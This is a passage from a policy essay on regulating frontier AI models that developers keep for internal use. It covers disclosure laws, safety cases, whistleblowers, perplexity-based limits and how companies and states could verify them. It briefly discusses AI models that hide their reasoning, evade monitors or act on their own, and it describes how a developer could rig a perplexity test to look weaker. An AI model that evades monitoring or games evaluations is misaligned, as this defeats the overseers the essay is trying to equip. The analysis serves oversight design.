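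The EU column depends on where the developer's staff use N. If the developer kept N away from its Dublin staff, Kwon and Casper's argument that EU law applies through internal use in the EU would no longer cover it.

By December the two states would have received six summaries, none of which would have gone to the public. They might describe N fully or hardly at all. Kwon and Casper found the same three problems across the EU rules, both state laws and a federal bill. First, it is unclear when the duties start, since neither state defines the "extensive" internal use that a framework must address. Second, companies decide for themselves which changes matter, so a series of small changes like those in June may never prompt a new assessment. Third, regulators receive the company's conclusions without the test data they would need to check them.

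Kwon and Casper suggest that the duty should begin when a model is used in certain ways, for instance when a company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. They also discuss the alternative of a fixed threshold, such as the total computing power used to run the model, which would be easier to verify but would track risk less closely. A sensible law could use both, so that the duty would still apply to companies that pass the threshold but describe important work as an experiment.

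### What developers could be made to disclose

Two 2026 proposals would put more content into these summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they cover any model a company uses for "privileged" work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the model is also on sale. The wider scope makes sense because a released model with access to the training system can do damage that a customer's copy can't.

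Charnock and colleagues list questions on capabilities, use, safeguards and governance, and would put these four first:

1. What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
2. How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

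A company could answer the first three questions in generalities, but the fourth requires a number that an examiner can compare with the company's records. A regulator who could ask only one of these questions should probably choose the fourth. For the second question, she should ask for claims specific enough to test.

Delaney and colleagues, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose something closer to a safety case. They organise the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, and apply all three to models that misbehave and to employees who misuse models. A model's means are its capabilities, including the ability to act unnoticed. Its motive is whether it is inclined to cause harm, and its opportunity depends on its permissions and on how well people monitor it. They expect the argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm to weaken first, as models improve. Companies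 would have to state the strongest objections to their own conclusions and explain any evidence they left out.

A model would be in scope if it posed a higher risk than anything the developer had released, because it was more capable, had fewer safeguards or came from a new kind of training. If a change undermined the previous safety case, the developer would have 14 days to send an update. Otherwise it would report every three months.

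For model N, this could mean a full report in April, an update after the extra training in June, a new safety case after the theft in September and a routine report in December. That is only one more report than each state would receive under current law, but events would prompt three of the four. The main weakness is that 14 days is a long time if a model is dangerous from the start. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use. A law could require a short check like this before use and the full report afterwards.

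The proposals conflict over whether relative standards are enough. Delaney and colleagues would accept internal use that adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available systems. Charnock and colleagues worry that a company could use a similar comparison to excuse weak internal governance, by pointing to rivals whose governance is worse. Comparing risks shows how much a hidden model adds, but a regulator also needs an absolute limit if the public systems are already dangerous.

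### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers can reasonably object that a report on internal models would help their competitors. Naming a model's family could reveal a new training run months before release, and figures on the computing power used for internal research could push rivals to speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can tell regulators first and the public later, or publish rounded figures. SB 53 already exempts the summaries from California's public records law and lets companies redact what they publish if they describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can. Companies must keep the unredacted text for five years, so investigators can later check what they removed.

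Confidentiality doesn't fully answer the objection about security. A description of how a company monitors its models would help a thief, a disloyal employee or a model trying to avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues therefore want information about insider threats kept in a separate confidential annex, and want companies to consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read the reports. But each state that receives a report holds another copy that could be stolen. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulation as a secure channel between states. A shared channel should be safer than fifty separate arrangements, though a single break-in would expose more.

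The most sensitive material could stay inside the company if someone there could check it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes auditors who report directly to the board, as they do in banks, and are allowed to see test results, logs and code. According to the paper, keeping the audit internal reduces the security risk but makes the audit somewhat less independent. Internal auditors could confirm that a summary matches the company's records, but an outside regulator would still have to trust the auditors.

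Nobody has a good estimate of the cost of reporting. Charnock and colleagues did not analyse it, but expect most of it to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up procedures. Later reports could reuse tests the company runs anyway. This is plausible for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. The heavier burden may fall on safety staff, who would have to write reports when they could be running tests. Delaney and colleagues would limit this work by letting companies reaffirm an earlier report when little has changed.

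Companies may also avoid looking for problems they would have to report. SB 53's wording, "any assessment", leaves room for this. The remedy is to require an assessment and specify the minimum it must cover.

### When a false claim breaks the law

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they comply with their own frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

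The rule covers claims about risk, but only some claims about capability. It covers a developer's claim that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, because that is clearly a statement about catastrophic risk. It does not cover a false claim that the model proved a theorem without human help. Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research is a harder case, but the good-faith exemption would probably protect it because it matched the company's private central estimate.

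Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use later. This holds only if someone eventually compares the record with the facts. If a company expects a 10% chance of being caught and a fine of $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000, far less than a false claim could add to a share sale. Damage to its reputation might cost the company far more than the fine. Still, a regulator weighing an unsupported announcement should not assume that SB 53 alone has made false announcements much less likely.

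American securities law is a stronger deterrent. Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue statements of material fact, and misleading half-truths, in connection with buying or selling securities. It also covers private companies' shares, but plaintiffs must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Investors who buy in a public offering can sue over a material misstatement in the registration document without proving intent. The statutory protection for many forecasts by listed companies does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's November declaration that it expected to meet its acceleration threshold appeared in its prospectus, which is a good reason to take it more seriously than a blog post.

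In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled charges against Presto Automation, which had falsely claimed that its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders. Most orders needed human intervention. A similar claim about an unreleased research model would be much harder to disprove, because no customers would see the model in use.

Securities law also protects investors, not the people a model might harm. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements. That rule would therefore usually allow the developer of model N to say nothing about it. The developer might be liable, however, if it told investors that its best model was the one on sale.

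Consumer protection law is less useful here. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims that matter to customers. In 2025, for example, it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although it was 53% accurate in tests on general text. Because nobody buys a hidden model, the Commission would have to show that a claim about it misled customers about something they could buy.

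### Protection for employees who speak up

All these rules depend on someone finding out the truth, and when a model stays inside the company, that person will often be an employee. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees" who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

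The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices by chance that a model has hidden its reasoning may not qualify. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill. Other staff can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but a dangerous model may not involve one.

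The list of people whom employees can tell with legal protection also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. This part of SB 53 would not protect the unnamed employees who told Axios about their companies' unreleased models, or a researcher who told METR something that her employer had not cleared. A law that relies on outside examiners should add those examiners to the list and require them to keep trade secrets confidential.

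Kwon and Casper note that the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review, and the unit will need sources inside the companies. Federal securities law also gives some employees a financial incentive to report breaches of that law. People whose original information leads to sanctions above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected.

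### Federal law

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that goes far beyond requiring a summary. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers. But Kwon and Casper point out that the bill punishes non-compliance by prohibiting deployment, which it defines as release outside the developer's custody. Officials might not know to ask the developer of model N for materials. If they did ask, the developer would be required to comply, but by refusing it would lose only permission to deploy a model it did not want to deploy.

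Other federal proposals could remove the state duties. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte was close to releasing a comprehensive bill that would override state AI laws. Representative Sam Liccardo refused to co-sponsor it because he thought it lacked critical safety requirements. The Trump administration also wants a single federal law to replace state ones, and an executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't itself repeal those laws, but Congress could override them by statute, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

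SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Congress could extend this approach to internal use by setting a national minimum standard and leaving states free to enforce it. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing them, officials would lose the quarterly summaries and New York's register, and would again depend on what companies chose to disclose.

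The same issue of Transformer describes a limit of voluntary access. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards with six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. Once GPT-5.5 went on sale, others could at least look for faults. A regulator who can't require a second test of a model like N may never learn whether the fix worked.

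## Agreements between rival developers and between states

State laws don't bind foreign governments, and a company that slows down alone may only lose its lead. Agreements between rivals could help with both problems. But each party would have to judge whether the others were complying, probably without ever being allowed to test the models in question.

### What rivals can agree to limit

Rivals could agree to limit how much computing power goes into training, how well a model scores on some measure, or what people use the model for. They could also promise to report certain events and admit inspectors.

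| Agreement | What the others must verify | How a party could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set number of operations | Where all large groups of AI chips are, and what the chips have been doing | Spread a run over many small sites, or record training as work for customers |
| No model beyond a set score | That the test was fair, and that the tested model is the party's best | Submit a weaker model, or make a strong one score badly |
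| No use of a new model for certain work, such as building its successor | What every copy of the model is doing | Relabel the work, or use a copy saved before training ended |
| Duty to report incidents and admit inspectors | That the reports are complete and the inspectors can go where they need to | Define incidents narrowly, or show inspectors only the declared sites |

A limit on compute applies to physical chips, which inspectors can count, but a party can obey it and still build much stronger models by training them more efficiently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits because of this weakness.

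Anthropic is trying out a waiting period for new models that advance the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). For 14 days after training ends, staff may not use such a model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. They may still use it for safety and security work if the company has found it safe to use internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

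An outsider would have to check compliance with such a rule using logs of what staff asked the model to do. Some of the work would be hard to classify, since a faster way of testing models helps both safety and capability research. The waiting period also starts only when training ends, so a company could avoid it by using a nearly finished copy while continuing to train it. At the current pace of development, a long wait would have a large effect. Anthropic's December charts show internal models from August, September and November 2026. Under a 90-day rule, researchers could not have used the August model to improve its successors until November, when the company already had at least one newer model.

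The other agreements depend on duties to report and to admit inspectors, though these duties limit nothing directly. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a party's refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, and presuming that it hides a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

### Why a rival may act on a claim it cannot test

Rival developers already respond to rumours. OpenAI says it took up the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that other researchers were close to a solution. Responding to a rumour can be reasonable even if the rumour is probably false.

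Suppose company B hears that company A has a hidden model far stronger than anything on sale, and thinks there is a 20% chance this is true. B would lose 100 units by falling that far behind. Speeding up its own training would halve that loss but add 4 units of expense and risk. This is worthwhile at any probability above 4 / (0.5 × 100), or 8%, so B speeds up. A then sees B buying chips and cutting short its tests, and may conclude that B has made a discovery. The two companies can end up racing even though neither has made a breakthrough.

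Bluffing about capabilities is dangerous. An exaggerated claim may attract investors or discourage a weak competitor, but a competitor that has the resources to race will probably do so. Hiding a real lead avoids provoking rivals until the news gets out, and then they also have reason to wonder what else the company has hidden.

Disclosure has mixed effects too. An honest figure calms a rival that had overestimated the company and alarms one that had underestimated it. Once some companies publish their figures, silence also becomes evidence. Let B think it 40% likely that A is well ahead, and expect A to publish its score 80% of the time if the two are level but only 10% of the time if A is ahead. If A publishes nothing, the probability that it is ahead rises to

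0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%.

The calculation assumes that B knows why companies stay silent, but B often won't know. After OpenAI published its losses in November, thezvi pointed out that securities law might keep Anthropic quiet until 14 December, because Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. Its silence that month was therefore weak evidence of a large lead.

How much a disclosure calms people also depends on how complete it is. On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios, experts noted that the attack requires an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were still alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. A foreign government that had learned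 of the attack from a spy, but not how much computing power it requires, would have had a much stronger reason to rush its own programme.

Publishing a score can also speed up a race by showing rivals that something is possible. OpenAI's chart shows that its loss began to fall about seven times as fast in 2026. The chart doesn't show why, but competitors now know that such an improvement can be made and may spend more to find it. One solution is for each company to give its figure to a neutral examiner, who tells the others only whether everyone is within the limit. The companies would reveal less, but would lose the reassurance of seeing each other's numbers.

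### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

In an OpenAI post on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not go beyond the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then set the next limit in the same way. He also asks for shared norms on how to test such models and attack their safety cases by the time anyone first uses them. These norms would cover models that never leave the company.

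The main measure would be log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text, and no developer could train a model to a score below the limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not say what that limit should be or when it should take effect. According to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal also leaves open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it, and who would verify it.

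The obvious first limit is 0.70, the top of the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. OpenAI has a model at about 0.76 and would reach 0.70 in roughly five months on its 2026 trend. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, at 0.819, would take about nine months at the same rate. A fixed limit would stop the leader first and let the others catch up, so the leader would have good reason to refuse unless it trusted the others to stop there too.

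An agreement would have to rely heavily on "other measurements", because a developer could stop pretraining at 0.71 and keep improving the model through reinforcement learning. Pachocki adds in the post that new methods can blur the line between the phases of training, so a developer might also dispute where pretraining ended. A second limit, set on a capability index, would partly close this gap. A developer would then have to stop at whichever limit it reached first.

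Responses so far have been more favourable to sharing figures than to accepting a limit. Sam Altman endorsed both. Microsoft published its score, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the company was committed to sharing more on a common test set. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the figures as a natural basis for limits and urged other companies to follow. Anthropic published its loss curve in December but argued for a capability index. Around the time of Pachocki's post, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people could hardly control "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own successors without limits. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports his call for safety measures but does not mention a commitment to Pachocki's limits. Hindustan Times doubts whether developers who publish their models' weights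 will accept a shared cap.

The same Asianet article mentions that California had sued OpenAI a week earlier, alleging that it knowingly developed models without the necessary safeguards. A company facing such a lawsuit gains from proposing restraint that binds everyone. But publishing the figures had a downside for OpenAI, which makes its proposal more credible than a call for caution without them.

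### What it would take to check the limit

Checking a common limit requires a fair test, an honest score and some assurance that nobody is hiding a better model.

The test text has to be new to every model, which rules out OpenAI's own codebase. Suleyman described Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set as a special case and said that the industry would need different data. Each developer could supply part of a secret text. An examiner could then score each model inside a secure enclave, using only the parts that other developers supplied, and report the results in bits per byte so that models with different tokenisers can be compared.

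Under a limit, a developer wants its model to look weak, which is easy to arrange if the examiner sees only a final score. The software that runs the model could shift 5% of each possible next token's probability to nonsense words. The right token would have 95% of its former probability, and log-perplexity would rise by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. A model at 0.66 would score 0.71 and appear to be within a limit of 0.70, although its ranking of real words would not have changed. An examiner who could read the code or see the individual probabilities would notice the manipulation.

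Proving that the declared model is the best one is much harder, because even a perfect test covers only the model the company submits. The examiner would also need records of how the company used all its chips and private interviews with staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. METR's study at Anthropic suggests that such evaluators can do at least part of this job, since METR saw scores for three unreleased models. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, suspects that METR's unredacted report also contains Anthropic's losses, though he has no inside information. But Anthropic chose which records to hand over, and METR's task was to estimate the pace of progress, not to search for undeclared models.

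Someone also has to decide when developers have reached the milestone. It should not be any of the developers, because they would all want the limit lifted. If the milestone were a monitor that catches at least 99% of a model's attempts to deceive people, examiners would need to plant about 300 attempts, and the monitor would have to catch every one, to support the claim at 95% confidence. Planted attempts might also be easier to catch than real ones.

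### What the pacing plans and the White House accord have produced

Pachocki's proposal followed two other attempts at restraint. Amodei's September essay proposed a three-step plan for pacing the frontier, his term for giving developers time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. On 29 September the leading American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

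| Proposal | What it asks for | What has followed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan, September | Embedded evaluators; common standards and limits among companies in democracies; coordination with authoritarian governments | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, with less access than promised; a US–China hotline |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary controls and audits | OpenAI presents its agreements with four assessors as fulfilling its commitments |
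| Pachocki's limits, November | A shared limit that developers lift only after a safety milestone | Loss figures from Microsoft and Anthropic |

Amodei's first step has produced the most results, probably because one company could take it alone. But thezvi concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access has not been entirely fulfilled in practice, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect.

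The second step has produced talks and unilateral measures. According to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, an OpenAI executive said that by mid-September the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging and need government support. Competition law is presumably the main difficulty, because an agreement between rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel.

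Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Smaller-scale research continues, and Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by January. Rivals have reason not to treat this as a binding commitment. As thezvi points out, Anthropic says in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

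By the end of November, Amodei had moved from voluntary steps to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal duties to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, as well as the waiting period and a power for the authorities to block training. He prefers this power to a cap on compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or use of a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety. Like Pachocki, Amodei gives no values for these thresholds.

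On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement. The accord's signatories can still ignore it without legal penalty.

### How states could check each other

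States have more ways to check an agreement than companies do, because they can inspect data centres, control exports and spy. They also have more ways to cheat. Baker and colleagues, in their July 2025 report, divide the problem into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of large groups of AI chips follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared ones. The report covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it leaves ordinary research alone. It describes six layers of verification:

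| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Chips keep traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total activity, while trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Code or data could be designed to fool the checks |
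| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a private channel | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. For now, a determined state could probably evade the first three, which need much more research, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on people. That works better when more people know about a secret project. If each person on the project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87% for a team of 200 but only 18% for a team of 20. A state can lower these chances by threatening its employees. Automating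 research with AI also lowers them, because a secret project then needs fewer people.

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), list mechanisms for verifying each requirement an agreement might include. To locate chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. Chips could also prove their location remotely by answering signed messages from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because a computer elsewhere can then answer in its place.

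Inspectors could rule out a large training run by accounting for the time of every chip or by restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to users, but it would keep the group from taking part efficiently in a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart consider restricting connections promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. It would do less to stop reinforcement learning, much of which consists of generating text.

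Inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a finished model to check how a country uses it. MIRI suggests keeping the weights inside one heavily secured and closely monitored data centre. It also suggests having an AI system that both countries trust examine the secret model and report only whether it obeys the rule, but this depends on future advances.

Secrecy is a problem for all of these methods. A state won't accept an inspection that gives its rival its model weights or reveals where its military computers are. Enclaves and trusted computing centres are meant to let inspectors confirm a fact without learning much else. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and want several parties to approve any enforcement action that uses the inspection equipment.

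### Showing that a hidden project does not exist

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because inspectors cannot visit every building in a country and one training run can be split across many small data centres. Few companies make the chips, so inspectors could look for a hidden project by checking whether all the chips are accounted for.

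In a hypothetical case, factory records show that a country has received 3 million advanced chips, but inspectors find only 2.95 million. The other 50,000 may be broken, stolen, miscounted or running in a hidden data centre. The Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimated that a training run of 10^27 operations needs at least 200,000 chips, so a run of 10^26 over the same period would need at least 20,000. The missing chips could be enough for the smaller run, but the larger one would take them at least four times as long. The inspectors can't certify that no hidden model exists, but they can estimate the largest training run it could have had. That limit becomes less reassuring every year, because better algorithms make it possible to train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

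Inspectors can also return, but repeat inspections help less if the same hiding place could defeat all of them. If each inspection has an independent 20% chance of finding a violation, the chance that at least one of ten finds it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the violator has a hiding place no inspection would find, such as an underground site unknown to the inspectors, and that without one, each inspection has an independent 40% chance of success. A single inspection still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is only about 50%.

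A clean inspection record is much weaker evidence of compliance if the inspections share a blind spot. A government that thought a rival was 30% likely to be cheating should lower its estimate to about 4% after ten clean, independent inspections, but only to 18% if one hiding place could have defeated them all. Six different methods, each with an independent 20% chance of detecting a violation, would together detect it 74% of the time. This is better than ten inspections with a shared blind spot, and is the main reason to use several layers of verification.

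The chance of detection also depends on how often inspectors visit. If they come once a month and a forbidden training run takes three months, they have three opportunities to catch it in time. With the same 20% chance of detection per visit, they would catch it at most 49% of the time. More inspections also produce more false alarms. With a 2% false alarm rate per visit, an honest country has an 18% chance of being falsely accused at least once in ten visits. An agreement therefore needs a procedure for investigating suspicions before anyone retaliates.

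### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are far from inspections of this kind. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after a summit between their presidents, Washington announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. At the end of that month, Amodei praised the White House for the channel and for encouraging further cooperation, and mentioned no later agreement.

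A hotline could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model broke into a Chinese network on its own, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that this was an accident and not an attack. But the explanation only helps if the other government believes it, and a hotline provides no way to check it. A hotline for incidents also doesn't require either country to reveal a model that hasn't caused an incident.

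Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chair and first head, has endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a wider pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. A principle this general is easy to sign, but to verify compliance, governments would have to turn it into rules about particular models and uses.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about what a crisis could achieve. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats that led even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. That possibility is a reason to develop the inspection methods now, because governments that suddenly want an agreement will be able to use only methods that already work.

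### The sceptics' case

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies already in the lead. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits but the many small developers of custom models cannot. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which answers most of this objection. That limit does not help a start-up that reaches the frontier, and it leaves out smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

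Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to the power that regulators would gain. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei discusses how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down. The danger is real, especially if the same equipment can both monitor chips and switch them off. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce it, as would requiring published reasons and a right of appeal.

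The most common objection to delaying a model is that rivals won't wait. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next model. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay uses up 12% to 23% of a lead of that size if China doesn't slow down. Amodei replies that export controls on chips can protect the lead, and that even one or two extra years of safety work before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk.

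Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement may be unnecessary for a while if strong export controls and security keep frontier AI in one country, because domestic law could then govern it. They point out that concentrating chips in fewer countries also makes an agreement easier to verify. But a country that can't buy the chips may see little reason to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that the exporter could relax its ban if inspectors could confirm how the country uses the chips. Verification would then benefit both sides, although current technology can't reliably verify chip use by a state determined to cheat.

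Others doubt that inspection would reveal much. thezvi worries that companies could easily game a required risk report, and says that Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and kept another as its real policy. Scher and Thiergart concede that most of the technical methods they list need years of research, but argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology if governments want an agreement badly enough to grant it. Inspectors can already count chips against a list of serial numbers, but they can't yet confirm what a rival state's chips have computed without seeing material that the state will want to keep secret.
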